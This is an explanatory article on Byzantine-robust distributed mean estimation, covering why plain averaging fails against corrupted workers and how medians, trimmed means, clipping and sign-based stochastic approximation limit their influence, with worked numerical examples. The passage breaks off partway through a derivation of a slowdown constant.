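# Byzantine-robust distributed mean estimation: how signs and medians limit the influence of corrupted workers

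## What is the server estimating, and why does averaging fail?

In Byzantine-robust distributed mean estimation, many machines each hold some data about a population, and a central server estimates the population's mean from the numbers they send. Some of the machines send false numbers, and the server does not know which ones. *Robust Mean Estimation under Quantization* (Abdalla and Chen, 2026) calls mean estimation arguably the most fundamental task of its kind in statistics. When every machine is honest, the server can simply average the reports. One family of methods for handling false reports is based on the median. These methods use only whether each report lies above or below some reference value, so how far a false report lies from that value has no effect.

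### The setting

The population has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each of m machines, called workers, holds n independent samples from it. An honest worker averages its samples and sends that one number to a central machine, the server. Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n, so an honest report has expected value μ and standard deviation σ/√n. If σ is 5 and each worker has 100 samples, honest reports have a standard deviation of 0.5.

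Of the m workers, a fraction α = b/m are corrupted, and these b workers may report anything. The server knows m, and many analyses assume it also knows b or an upper limit on b, but it doesn't know which workers are corrupted. It must combine the reports x₁, …, xₘ into one estimate, using a function called the aggregation rule. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, write the rule as a function of all the reports, with the plain average as the classical choice. In many applications each report is a list of d numbers instead of one, where d is the dimension of the problem.

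### Traitors and what they may do

The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which deals with failed computer components that send conflicting information to different parts of a system. The paper presents the problem as a story in which divisions of the Byzantine army surround an enemy city, the generals communicate only by messenger, and some of the generals are traitors who may do anything they wish. The loyal generals have to agree on a common plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. Lamport has explained that he wanted a nationality that would offend no reader, and that he changed his first choice, Albanian, after Jack Goldberg realized that there were Albanians outside Albania.

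Much of the generals' difficulty is making sure that they all act on the same information, since a traitor can tell different generals different things. The estimation problem avoids this difficulty because a single server, assumed to be reliable, receives every report and computes the estimate alone. As with the generals, though, a few traitors should do little harm. For a choice between attack and retreat, Lamport and colleagues proposed a majority vote. They observed that a small number of traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split, in which case neither decision could be called bad. An average of numbers doesn't have this protection.

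Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, assume that the adversary knows the number of workers, all the data they hold, the programs that the workers and the server run, and even the random bits the server generates. Corrupted workers may collude, and the adversary may control a different set of them in each round of communication. They cannot alter the stored data, but they can send false reports about it. A worker that sends nothing also counts as faulty, and the server fills in an arbitrary value for it. Ganesh, Reiffers-Masson and Thoppe (2023), in *Online Learning with Adversaries*, consider a server that queries workers repeatedly, where a corrupted worker's answer can change with every query and depend on the whole history. Such an adversary is usually called "omniscient".

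The model assumes that corrupted workers can read the other workers' memory, which a broken thermometer would not be able to do. This generous assumption is useful because a guarantee proved under it holds whatever causes a false report, including a crash, a software fault or a coordinated attack.

In a closely related model from statistics, which Abdalla and Chen trace back to Huber, an adversary can change a fixed share of the sample in any way. The two models are equivalent when each worker holds a single sample. When n is larger, corruption affects whole workers, and the server sees only each worker's report, not its samples.

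### Where false reports come from

*Tight Convergence Rates for Online Distributed Linear Estimation with Adversarial Measurements* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at settings such as sensor networks and network monitoring. In the simplest case, every sensor measures the same quantity with some noise, and a few sensors have failed or are under someone else's control. In the paper's more general version, each worker observes only one known combination of the unknown quantities, and the server has to reconstruct the mean from these observations.

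Phones are a second case. In federated learning, which Google researchers proposed, phones help train a shared model while their owners' data stay on the device. Chen and colleagues cite Google's tests with its Gboard keyboard. An outsider can reprogram a phone and take full control of it. Each phone also holds little data, so n is small and m is large.

The largest reports come from training a neural network on many processors. Each worker computes a gradient, a list with one number per adjustable parameter that shows how to change the model to reduce its error, and the server combines the gradients before updating the model. Every training step is therefore a mean-estimation problem in d dimensions. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) uses robust mean estimation to estimate the gradient when honest machines sample from one distribution and corrupted machines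 can sample from any distribution.

Workers can send wrong values even without an attacker, because processors sometimes produce wrong results without any error signal, a fault called silent data corruption. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), it caused 1.4% of the unexpected processor interruptions during the training of Meta's Llama 3, and it reportedly occurred once every week or two during the training of Google's Gemini. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from production because of this fault. Most of the resulting errors in the gradients were small, but they could still make the training loss spike or lead the model to different final weights.

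Attackers become a more serious worry when strangers can join a training run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that outside contributors trained over the internet in return for rewards, with no approved list of participants. *Agora* (2026) reports a similar open run for a model with 8.6 billion parameters, with 330 contributor nodes over 40 days. In the Covenant run, a validator scored the updates and chose which to include, rather than relying on a plain average. The system also rescaled each update relative to the median size, so that no participant could dominate by sending an enormous one.

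### One false report is enough

Take eight honest workers whose reports are

9.1, 9.4, 9.6, 9.8, 9.9, 10.1, 10.3 and 10.5.

The eight reports add up to 78.7 and average 9.84. To make the server output 50, a corrupted ninth worker that knows these reports needs all nine to add up to 450, so it sends 450 − 78.7 = 371.3. To make the server output −5 instead, it sends −123.7.

The trick has nothing to do with equal weights. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that it defeats every linear rule, meaning every rule of the form

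F(x₁, …, xₘ) = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₘxₘ

with fixed weights λ, none of them zero. Let u be the output that the corrupted worker wants, and let it be worker m. It sends

xₘ = (u − λ₁x₁ − … − λₘ₋₁xₘ₋₁) / λₘ.

Multiplying by λₘ and adding the other terms cancels every honest contribution and leaves u. The same proof works when the reports and u are vectors of any dimension.

A corrupted worker can make up for a smaller weight by sending a larger number. With a weight of 1/100, it has to send a number ten times larger than with a weight of 1/10 to have the same effect. A weight of zero would exclude the worker, but, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the server would first have to know which worker to exclude. If a corrupted worker cannot see the other reports, it cannot set the output exactly, but it can still move the average any distance by sending a large enough number.

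From here on, the running example has the eight honest workers above and three corrupted ones that each report 1000, so m = 11, b = 3 and α = 3/11, or about 27%. The reports add up to 3078.7 and average about 280, although no honest worker reported more than 10.5.

Averaging only a random subset of the reports does not help. Chen and colleagues reject the idea because their adversary knows the server's random bits and so knows which workers the server will pick. Even without that knowledge, the adversary would usually succeed. If the server draws five of the eleven reports at random, only 56 of the 462 possible draws contain no corrupted report, so at least one 1000 gets into the average about 88% of the time.

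### Why not throw out the outliers?

Anyone who reads the list would cross out the three 1000s and average the rest, but it is harder to write a rule that does this. A common rule discards every report more than three standard deviations from the average. Here the 1000s raise the average to 280 and the standard deviation of the eleven reports to about 441. Each 1000 is therefore only about 1.6 standard deviations from the average, and the rule discards nothing.

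The server could also pick the one report with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule tolerates a single corrupted worker but fails against two that collude. In the running example, suppose two of the three corrupted workers send 1000 and the third sends 207.87, the average of the other ten reports. The third report then equals the average of all eleven, which is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the reports, so the server picks 207.87.

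A better filter would catch these cases, but no filter can catch a false report that looks like an honest one. Suppose the three corrupted workers each send 10.5, the same value that one honest worker sends. The server can't tell these four reports apart, and the average of all eleven reports is 10.02, compared with 9.84 for the honest ones alone. This shift of 0.18 is larger than the ordinary random error in the average of the eight honest reports, which is about 0.16. Rescaling large updates, as in the Covenant run, doesn't help here because the false reports are already of ordinary size.

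In training, too, false messages of moderate size are hard to detect, and even a few machines sending them can significantly reduce performance (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*). *TrainSDC* (2026) similarly finds that the hardware fault with the largest immediate deviation is not necessarily the most harmful, since some errors fade as training goes on while others bias later updates and cause lasting damage.

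The server could check reports by having several workers repeat the same computation on the same data, but Blanchard and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of spreading the work. Some methods instead test each report against a clean dataset kept by the server, though Ganesh and colleagues consider such a dataset undesirable for privacy reasons and Ruan and colleagues note that it is often unavailable. Without either check, the server has only the m reports and its choice of aggregation rule.

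### Bias, variance and what to ask of a rule

Bias and variance measure how good that choice is. The bias of an estimator is the difference between its expected value and μ. Its variance is the expected squared distance between the estimate and its expected value. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance.

When all workers are honest, the average has no bias and a variance of σ²/(nm). If the b corrupted workers all send μ + c for some constant c, the average has a bias of αc, and its variance falls to (1 − α)σ²/(nm) because constants add no noise. Adding samples or workers reduces the variance but doesn't change the bias as long as c and α stay the same.

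Even a plausible lie can bias the average by more than its random error. Take c = σ/√n, one standard deviation of an honest report, which no test would flag. The bias is then ασ/√n, and the random error of the average is roughly σ/√(nm). The bias is larger when α exceeds 1/√m, or equivalently when b exceeds √m. With 10,000 phones, that takes just over 100 corrupted ones, about 1% of the total. Yin and colleagues describe the problem with the same quantities, using 1/√n for the spread of a single machine's report, α for the bias that Byzantine machines cause, and 1/√m for the benefit of averaging over many normal machines.

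A good rule therefore needs both survival and accuracy. Survival means that the estimate stays within a bounded distance of μ whatever the corrupted workers send, as long as α is below some limit (the breakdown point). Accuracy means that bias and variance are small, preferably close to those of the plain average when no worker is corrupted. Each is easy to achieve without the other. Yin and colleagues give the example of a server that always outputs zero, which no Byzantine worker can affect but which is statistically useless. The plain average is accurate when all workers are honest, but a single corrupted worker can move it arbitrarily far. The median, which is 10.1 for the eleven reports in the running example, is the simplest rule that plausibly has both properties.

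## Why does a sign or a median limit what one worker can do?

The median of the eleven reports is 10.1, and it would stay 10.1 if the three corrupted workers sent a million instead of 1000. The average would rise from about 280 to about 273,000. The two rules behave differently because they minimise different measures of distance from the reports.

### Pulls and votes

Suppose the server tries out a candidate estimate t and scores it by the sum of squared distances to the reports:

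S(t) = (x₁ − t)² + (x₂ − t)² + … + (xₘ − t)².

The slope of S at t is −2 times the sum of the differences xᵢ − t. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the differences there add up to zero, which happens only at the average. Each report pulls the estimate toward itself with a strength equal to its distance from t. In the running example, where the average is 279.9, each report of 1000 pulls up with a strength of about 720. The eight honest reports balance the three reports of 1000 only because they are, on average, about 270 below the estimate.

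Now let the server score t by the sum of absolute distances:

A(t) = |x₁ − t| + |x₂ − t| + … + |xₘ − t|.

If t moves up by a small amount, it gets that much closer to every report above it and that much farther from every report below it. The slope of A is therefore the number of reports below t minus the number above. The slope doesn't depend on how far away the reports are, so each report counts as one vote, up or down. The vote is sign(xᵢ − t), which is +1 for a report above t, −1 for a report below it and 0 for a report equal to it. The median is the point where the votes balance. At 10.1, five reports lie below (9.1, 9.4, 9.6, 9.8 and 9.9) and five lie above (10.3, 10.5 and the three 1000s). When m is even, the votes balance everywhere between the two middle reports, and the median is usually taken to be their midpoint.

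A corrupted worker can still choose which way to vote. If one of the three corrupted workers switches its report from 1000 to −1000, six reports lie below 10.1 and four above, so the median moves down to the next report, 9.9. Sending 9.5 would have the same effect.

### The bracket

Counting votes also gives a guarantee for several corrupted workers at once. Let m be odd and let k = (m + 1)/2, so that the median is the k-th smallest of all m reports. Suppose b reports are corrupted, with b smaller than k, and write h(1) ≤ h(2) ≤ … ≤ h(m − b) for the honest reports in increasing order. Then, whatever the corrupted workers send,

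h(k − b) ≤ median ≤ h(k).

The k-th smallest of all the reports is at most h(k), because k honest reports lie at or below h(k). It is also at least h(k − b). Fewer than k − b honest reports lie strictly below h(k − b), so even if all b corrupted reports lie there too, the total below h(k − b) is less than k.

The running example has k = 6 and b = 3, so the median must lie between the third and sixth smallest honest reports, 9.6 and 10.1. The corrupted workers can push the median up to 10.1 by all sending large numbers, or down to 9.6 by all sending small ones. The honest reports alone have a median of 9.85, so the corrupted workers can shift it by at most 0.25 in either direction.

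The corrupted workers don't need extreme numbers to cause this shift. When they each sent 10.5, the plausible lie that moved the average by 0.18, the median also went to 10.1. The median does slightly worse than the average against that lie, because any report above 10.1 moves the median as far as an extreme one would. Its advantage is that the corrupted workers can't do more damage by exaggerating.

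Weaker versions of the bracket appear in work on computers that must agree with one another despite faults. One such paper, *AutoPilot* (2026), uses a similar counting argument to prove that the median of at least 2b + 1 reports stays between the smallest and largest honest reports, which are 9.1 and 10.5 in the running example. The difference between this range and the bracket matters more when there are many workers. Among 10,000 phones with normally distributed reports, the most extreme honest reports typically lie almost four standard deviations from the middle. If 100 of the phones are corrupted, the bracket keeps the median within about 0.013 standard deviations of the middle.

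*SENATE* (2018) is a protocol for wireless networks in which the nodes must agree on one value without a central server. It aims for "median validity", which means the agreed value can be at most *f* places from the honest median in sorted order, where *f* is the maximum number of faulty nodes. In the running example, this allows a range of 9.1 to 10.3, which is wider than the 9.6 to 10.1 that a reliable server can guarantee.

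The trimmed mean, which averages the reports left after the server drops the b largest and the b smallest, offers similar protection. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives a short argument for this. At most b corrupted reports can be larger than every honest one, so the server drops them all. The same is true of corrupted reports smaller than every honest one, so any remaining corrupted report lies within the honest range. With three reports of 1000 the trimmed mean is 10.12, and with three reports of −1000 it is 9.56.

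### The influence function

The bracket depends on the particular honest reports. The influence function, which Hampel (1973) calls the influence curve in *Robust Estimation*, is a more general measure of what a single report can do. It is roughly the change in the estimate when one observation is added at x.

For the exact definition, let F be the distribution of honest reports and T(F) the value that the estimator would give with an unlimited supply of reports from F. Replace a small share ε of F with reports that all equal x, and write Δₓ for the distribution that always gives x. The influence function is the movement of the estimate per unit of ε:

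IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εΔₓ) − T(F)] / ε.

One report among m makes up a share of 1/m, so it moves the estimate by about IF(x)/m.

For the mean, the mixture has the value (1 − ε)μ + εx, which differs from μ by ε(x − μ). Its influence function is therefore

IF(x) = x − μ,

which grows without limit as x moves away.

For the median, assume that F is symmetric, so that its median is also μ, and let f be its density. Put the share ε somewhere above μ. Only (1 − ε)/2 of the distribution now lies below μ, which is short of one half by ε/2, so the median has to move up until it has passed that much of the distribution. A small step δ passes about f(μ)δ. Setting this equal to ε/2 gives δ = ε/(2f(μ)), and the influence function is

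IF(x) = sign(x − μ) / (2f(μ)).

Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, gets the same result by differentiating the equation that defines the median. The value x enters only through its sign.

How far the median moves also depends on the density in the denominator. When many honest reports lie close to μ, the median needs to move only a short distance to pass enough of them to restore the balance. When few do, the same vote moves it much farther. Suppose that five honest workers report values near 5, five report values near 15, and an eleventh worker is corrupted. That worker can place the median anywhere in the gap, although the honest average is about 10. An evenly split vote among the generals was just as easy to swing, but either outcome was acceptable there, whereas an estimate at either edge of the gap would be off by about 5.

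Normally distributed reports have no such gap. If an honest report has standard deviation s = σ/√n, the normal density at its centre is 1/(s√(2π)). The median's influence is therefore at most s√(π/2), or about 1.25s, and one of m reports moves the median by at most about 1.25s/m. When s is 0.5, a false report can move the median by about 0.06 with eleven workers and about 0.0006 with a thousand.

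These figures are for an added report. The effect doubles when a worker whose honest report would have been low sends a high one instead, because this removes a vote on one side and adds one on the other. In the running example, the honest reports have a standard deviation of about 0.47, so the formula predicts that each switched vote moves the median by 0.11. The median actually moves from 10.1 to 9.9, 9.8 and 9.6, in steps of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The formula is meant for many workers and a tiny corrupted fraction, and the running example has neither. Loh's notes reproduce a rule of thumb from a textbook that Hampel co-wrote: such predictions are quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. The median's breakdown point is one half, so these limits are 12.5% and 25%. The running example, at 27%, is just past the second.

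Hampel's survey compares the mean and the median on ten measurements, one per patient, of how much more sleep one drug gave than another. Nine lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. Removing the tenth lowers the mean from 1.58 to 1.24 but leaves the median at 1.3.

### Clipping and Huber's estimator

The median limits the influence of honest reports in the same way as false ones. An honest report just above μ moves the median as much as a report a hundred standard deviations above μ. For normal data, about 79% of honest reports fall within 1.25 standard deviations of μ, and each of these has more influence on the median than it would have on the mean. This extra sensitivity near the centre makes the median somewhat less accurate than the mean when all workers are honest.

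Huber's estimator, from 1964, is a compromise between the mean and the median. Each report pulls the estimate towards itself with a strength equal to its distance from the estimate, as for the mean, but capped at a limit L. The estimate is the point where these pulls cancel. If L is very large, no report reaches the cap and the result is the mean. As L shrinks towards zero, almost every report pulls with the same strength, and the result approaches the median.

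In Loh's notes, the influence of a report is its limited pull divided by the share of honest reports within L of μ. Hampel gives L = 1.5 standard deviations as an example. About 87% of normally distributed reports lie within that limit, so a report's influence is at most 1.5/0.87, or about 1.73 standard deviations. The table gives the influence of one report under each rule, in standard deviations of an honest report. Dividing by m gives the actual shift in the estimate.

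| Distance of the report from μ | Mean | Huber, L = 1.5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.73 | 1.25 |

In the running example, 1.5 standard deviations of the honest reports is about 0.7. With that limit and three reports of 1000, Huber's estimate is 10.15, close to the median of 10.1.

The server, however, doesn't know which reports are honest, so it can't compute their standard deviation. If it uses the standard deviation of all eleven reports, 441, the limit becomes about 661 and the estimate comes out near 258, hardly better than the average. A robust measure of spread prevents an error this large, but corrupted reports still affect it. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, study estimators that first compute a spread and then a centre. They find no closed formula for the worst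 shift, because false reports disturb both steps, and derive upper and lower bounds instead. The median avoids this problem because it needs no estimate of the spread.

Clipping is simpler than Huber's estimator. The server fixes an interval in advance, replaces any report outside it with the nearest endpoint, and averages the results. If the interval has half-width L, one of the m workers can shift the average by at most 2L/m, and a corrupted fraction α can shift the average by at most 2αL. Abdalla and Chen prove this bound for a one-bit version of the method. They call clipping a trimmed mean, although it moves extreme values rather than dropping them.

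The interval has to be in the right place and wide enough. If a population's mean depends heavily on rare large values, a narrow interval cuts them off and biases the estimate even when every worker is honest. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) notes that too small a clipping level can also noticeably bias the updates in training. It still uses clipping because a server that samples a few workers in each round will sometimes draw a corrupted majority, and clipping then limits the damage while a median offers no protection. The clipping level scales with the size of the model's latest step, so the possible damage shrinks as the steps do.

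### A cap on each worker is not a cap on the coalition

Near the centre of the honest reports, the honest votes split about evenly and cancel. Corrupted workers can all vote for the same side, so their votes need not cancel. The median then moves until the honest votes have an equal surplus in the opposite direction. In the running example, five honest reports lie below 10.1 and two lie above, so a surplus of three honest downward votes offsets the three upward votes from corrupted workers.

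Corrupted workers can move the median farther when there are more of them. If seven corrupted workers report 1000 alongside the eight honest ones, the median is 10.5, the largest honest report. If nine do, the median is 1000, because the corrupted workers outnumber the honest ones. Ganesh and colleagues found the same limit in an experiment with five workers and a sign-based estimator. The estimate converged to the true mean with two corrupted workers and diverged with three, although the sign limited each worker's effect at every step.

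Ke and Avella Medina measure the combined effect of corrupted reports as the largest shift in the estimate that an adversary can cause by changing b of the m reports. For estimators that limit each report's pull, the worst attack moves the b smallest reports to the far right or the b largest to the far left. This attack moves the median b places along the sorted list, and the size of the shift depends on the gaps between reports. In their simulations with a Huber-type estimator and 1000 observations, samples with heavier tails tended to shift more for the same number of changed values. The breakdown point does not reflect this difference because it is only the fraction of corrupted reports at which the shift becomes unlimited.

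The slope argument still works when a server gives some workers more votes than others, as it may do when they have more data. At any point above all the honest reports, all the honest weight pulls the estimate down, so the estimate cannot settle there as long as the corrupted workers hold less than half of the total weight. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (González Cázares and Jaramillo Gil, 2026) uses this argument for a weighted median that estimates the size of noise. An adversary that can choose which workers to corrupt will choose those with the most weight, so unequal weights can reduce the number of corrupted workers the estimate tolerates. For one choice of weights with normal noise, the paper's guarantee covers corruption of only about 24% of the data, compared with nearly 50% for the ordinary median.

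### Where the sign is taken

Three designs use this idea, and people often confuse them because all involve medians or signs. They differ in what the workers send and how much the server learns about each worker.

| Design | What a worker sends | What the server sees | What limits a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of full reports | A number | Every number | Only its place in the sorted list counts |
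| Server takes the signs | A number | Every number | It can change only the direction of a step |
| Workers send only signs | One bit | Only the bits | The message has only two possible values |

In the first row, the server collects the numbers, sorts them and picks the middle one. It learns each worker's report exactly.

Ganesh and colleagues' method belongs in the second row. Workers send ordinary numbers, and the server keeps a running average for each worker. It compares each average with its current estimate and moves the estimate a set distance up or down according to the sign of the difference. A corrupted worker can send an enormous number, but this distorts only that worker's running average, which affects the estimate only through the sign of the difference. Using the sign offers no privacy, because the server receives and stores information about the size of every report.

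In Abdalla and Chen's method, each worker adds random noise from a known distribution, called the dither, to its value and sends one bit, the sign of the result. The server never receives the value itself, which saves communication and, as they note, reduces the chance of leaking sensitive information. This protection is partial because the bits on average reproduce the clipped value, so a worker that sent many bits about the same number, each with fresh noise, would gradually reveal it.

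Sending bits does not by itself make a method robust. Abdalla and Chen point to an earlier method that estimates the mean from the data and then encodes the estimate in bits. A single corrupted bit can ruin the result, because the bits are parts of one number and do not have equal weight. In their own method, each bit depends on only one sample and all bits have the same weight in the average, so one false bit has a small and known effect.

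The designs also differ in when the server can update its estimate. A median needs a batch of reports. Roy and colleagues describe methods for workers that report at different times, where the server waits until enough reports have arrived and then takes a median or trimmed mean. A server that takes the sign of the difference between each report and its own estimate can update after a single report.

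## How does a server run a sign-based estimator, step by step?

In the method of Ganesh and colleagues, the server stores m + 1 numbers: a running average yᵢ for each worker i and its current estimate x. Workers keep drawing samples while the procedure runs, and each report is one new sample. At step t, the server does three things.

1. It picks one worker i at random, each with the same probability, and asks for a sample.
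2. It moves the estimate a distance γₜ towards the average it already holds for that worker: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γₜ sign(yᵢ − xₜ).
3. It uses the new sample Y to update that worker's average: yᵢ ← yᵢ + βₜ(Y − yᵢ).

The server fixes the step sizes γₜ and βₜ in advance. Both are positive and shrink over time. If β is 1 for a worker's first sample, 1/2 for its second and 1/3 for its third, then yᵢ is the average of the samples so far. Samples of 9, 12 and 9 would give running averages of 9, 10.5 and 10.

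The averaging removes noise from the honest votes, but it does not restrain a corrupted worker, which can put its average on either side of x with one sufficiently large report. *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (Paul, Roy and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to model training and explains that the expected sign of a noisy number generally differs from the sign of its expected value. A server that took the signs of raw samples would settle at the median of the population instead of its mean. If the noise is symmetric, these signs still recover the true value, as *Tackling heavy-tailed noise in distributed estimation* (Bajovic, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2024) shows for a network without corrupted workers.

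### All workers at once, or one at a time

The synchronous version works in rounds. In each round every worker sends a sample, the server updates every average, and the estimate moves by the sum of all the votes:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γₜ [sign(y₁ − xₜ) + … + sign(yₘ − xₜ)].

Dividing the sum by m is the same as using a smaller γ. The server has to wait for the slowest worker in every round. If it uses one worker at a time instead, m single steps have the same effect on average as one round, but the order of the votes is random.

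If the server processed samples as they came in instead of choosing which worker to ask, two corrupted workers that answered twice as often as three honest ones would cast four of every seven votes. Paul and colleagues suggest weighting each step by the inverse of the worker's response probability, so that a worker that answers twice as often moves the estimate half as far with each answer.

### Five workers by hand

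In this example, three of the five workers are honest, and their running averages have already settled at the true mean, 10. The other two are corrupted and always vote to lower the estimate. The estimate starts at 0, the server works in rounds, and γ stays at 0.1.

In each round, three votes go up and two go down, so the net vote is +1 and the estimate rises by 0.1. With five honest workers, the net vote would be +5 and the estimate would rise by 0.5. The estimate still reaches 10, but it takes 100 rounds instead of 20.

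At exactly 10 the honest votes are all zero, and the two corrupted votes push the estimate down to 9.8. It then climbs to 9.9, returns to 10 and falls again. The estimate lands exactly on 10 only because the numbers are round. If it starts at 0.05, it passes from 9.95 to 10.05, where all five workers vote down, so it drops by 0.5 to 9.55 and takes five rounds to climb back. This cycle repeats forever with an average of 9.8, so the corrupted workers cause a lasting error in the direction they vote. A step of 0.01 makes the error ten times smaller, but the estimate then needs 1000 rounds to reach 10.

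The oscillation comes from the kink at the minimum of the absolute distance. The slope of a squared distance shrinks near the minimum, so even a method with a constant step size slows down as it gets close. The slope of an absolute distance keeps its full size right up to the minimum. *Discrete graphical models* (2020) illustrates more generally that on functions that are not smooth, constant steps lead to oscillation around the optimum, while steps that shrink to zero allow convergence.

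Querying one worker at a time makes the estimate fluctuate more. Below 10, the estimate goes up by 0.1 with probability 3/5 and down by 0.1 with probability 2/5, an average gain of 0.02 per query. It therefore needs about 500 queries to reach 10, the same number of votes as 100 rounds. The long-run average is again 9.8, but a run of corrupted votes can now move the estimate far from the mean. It is more than 1 below the mean about 1.4% of the time, whereas in the round-based version it never fell below 9.55.

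So the steps have to shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, because otherwise the estimate could stop short of a distant mean. Steps of 1/√t work because they go to zero while the first t of them add up to roughly 2√t, which grows without limit. With these steps and a net vote of +1, the estimate passes 10 in round 33, while five honest workers would get it there in round 3. The delay is now more than fivefold because later steps are shorter. Distance grows like √t, so over long distances a net vote one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many rounds.

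### The drift always points to the mean

More generally, suppose that every honest average equals μ and that x lies below μ. All m − b honest workers vote up. If all b corrupted workers vote down, the net vote is m − 2b, which is still positive whenever honest workers outnumber corrupted ones. When x lies above μ, the net vote is at most −(m − 2b). The corrupted workers can therefore change how fast the estimate moves, by varying the size of the net vote between m − 2b and m, but they can't reverse its direction.

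To turn this into a proof, Ganesh and colleagues treat the path of x as a curve in continuous time, a good approximation once the steps are tiny. An ordinary differential equation assigns one velocity to each position. That won't do here, since the corrupted workers can vote differently each time the estimate passes the same point. A differential inclusion assigns each position a set of permitted velocities, and every path whose velocity stays within the set counts as a solution. For the scalar mean it is

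dx/dt ∈ [m − 2b, m] when x < μ,

dx/dt ∈ [−m, −(m − 2b)] when x > μ,

dx/dt ∈ [−m, m] when x = μ.

In the five-worker example, the estimate's velocity can be anything from +1 to +5 when the estimate is below 10. Any result proved for all solutions therefore holds for every strategy the corrupted workers could choose.

In *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions*, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2005) worked out how algorithms with random noise and shrinking steps follow such inclusions. Their main applications were in game theory, where the other players or "nature" make the unpredictable choices. One of their small examples is the case of a single honest worker with μ = 0. The velocity is −1 above zero, +1 below zero, and anything from −1 to +1 at zero. A path that reaches zero stays there, because its velocity would have to point back as soon as it left.

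They also mention dry friction as a possible application, and it illustrates what happens at μ. A block on a table stays still under a push weaker than the maximum friction, because the friction takes whatever value cancels the push. In the example, the corrupted workers push with a strength of 2, and the honest votes can resist with up to 3.

The formal argument uses a quantity that falls along every solution, called a Lyapunov function. Half the squared distance, (x − μ)²/2, changes at the rate

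(x − μ) · dx/dt ≤ −(m − 2b)|x − μ|,

so it falls until x reaches μ, which takes at most |x₀ − μ|/(m − 2b) units of time. One might expect the natural choice to be the sum of absolute distances, since that is what the algorithm tries to reduce. For the general version of their problem, in which workers measure different combinations of several unknowns, Ganesh and colleagues could not verify that this sum works under attack, and they used the squared distance instead.

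Unlike the smooth path, the real algorithm takes each vote from a random worker, and the honest averages aren't exactly μ. The estimate could in principle move far from μ before the drift pulls it back. The proof rules this out by bounding the squared distance with a random process that is never negative and has zero expected change at each step. Such a process converges with probability 1, so the estimate can't diverge to infinity. The resulting theorem is that xₜ converges to μ with probability 1 if the step sizes meet certain conditions and, in the scalar case, b is less than m/2. The limit on b is necessary even without noise.

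This limit is why the estimate in their five-worker simulation converged with two corrupted workers but not with three. Three corrupted workers can produce a net vote of −1 no matter how low the estimate already is. The step sizes sum to infinity so that the estimate can reach a distant mean, but this also lets a corrupted majority push it arbitrarily far away. The sign still limits how quickly this happens. With steps of 1/√t and a net vote of −1, the estimate moves about 200 in 10,000 rounds. Roy and colleagues also keep the estimate inside a bounded interval known to contain μ, so in their version a corrupted majority could drive it only to the edge.

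### Why there are two step sizes

So far the honest averages have all equaled the true mean, 10. Suppose instead that they are 8, 11 and 12, and that the two corrupted workers vote down. At x = 9 two workers vote up and three down, and at x = 7 three vote up and two down, so the estimate moves toward 8, the median of the five averages. It can't settle at 10 until the honest averages do.

Noisy averages do limited harm in the meantime, because an honest worker votes the wrong way only if x lies between yᵢ and μ. In that case, x is already at least as close to μ as yᵢ is.

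The 2023 proof requires γₜ/βₜ to go to zero, so that changes in x become negligible compared with changes in the averages and the averages settle first. This standard technique is called two-timescale stochastic approximation. Both variables update at the same time, but Borkar (2024) explains in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* that one can treat the slow variable as fixed when studying the fast one, and the fast variable as already settled when studying the slow one.

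Estimating a fixed mean doesn't require the faster schedule for y, although that proof does. The averages don't depend on x, so each honest one converges to μ however the estimate moves. Roy and colleagues prove their rates with γₜ = 1/√(t + 1) and βₜ = 1/(t + 1), so the estimate takes larger steps than the averages. Their proof needs the errors of the averages to shrink fast enough, and the average of t samples has an error of about σ/√t regardless of γ. The faster schedule matters in the training method of Paul and colleagues, because the averages there follow a gradient that changes every time the model moves. If they updated too slowly, they would reflect the gradients of earlier models rather than the current one.

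The 2023 conditions also require the squares of the steps to have a finite sum, which rules out 1/√t. Permitted choices include γₜ = t^(−0.7) with βₜ = t^(−0.65), or γₜ = t^(−0.9) with βₜ = t^(−0.6). These choices can make convergence much slower. If the server queries the five workers from the earlier example one at a time, with a first step of 1, the average drift is γₜ/5, so the steps must add up to 50 for the estimate to travel from 0 to 10. This takes about 660 queries with γₜ = 1/√t, about 10,000 with t^(−0.7), and about 55 million with t^(−0.9). A larger first step would reduce all three numbers. A guarantee of convergence with probability 1 does not specify when the estimate will be accurate, and the 2026 paper fills this gap.

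### The slowdown factor and the rate

Roy and colleagues express the effect of the corrupted workers through a constant K, which they define for the general problem. It depends on η, the smallest surplus of honest pull over corrupted pull, per worker and per unit of distance from the mean. When every worker measures the same scalar, each worker pulls with the same strength, and

η = [(m − b) − b]/m = 1 − 2α.

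Their definition K = 1 + 2b/(mη) then becomes

K = 1 + 2α/(1 − 2α) = 1/(1 − 2α).

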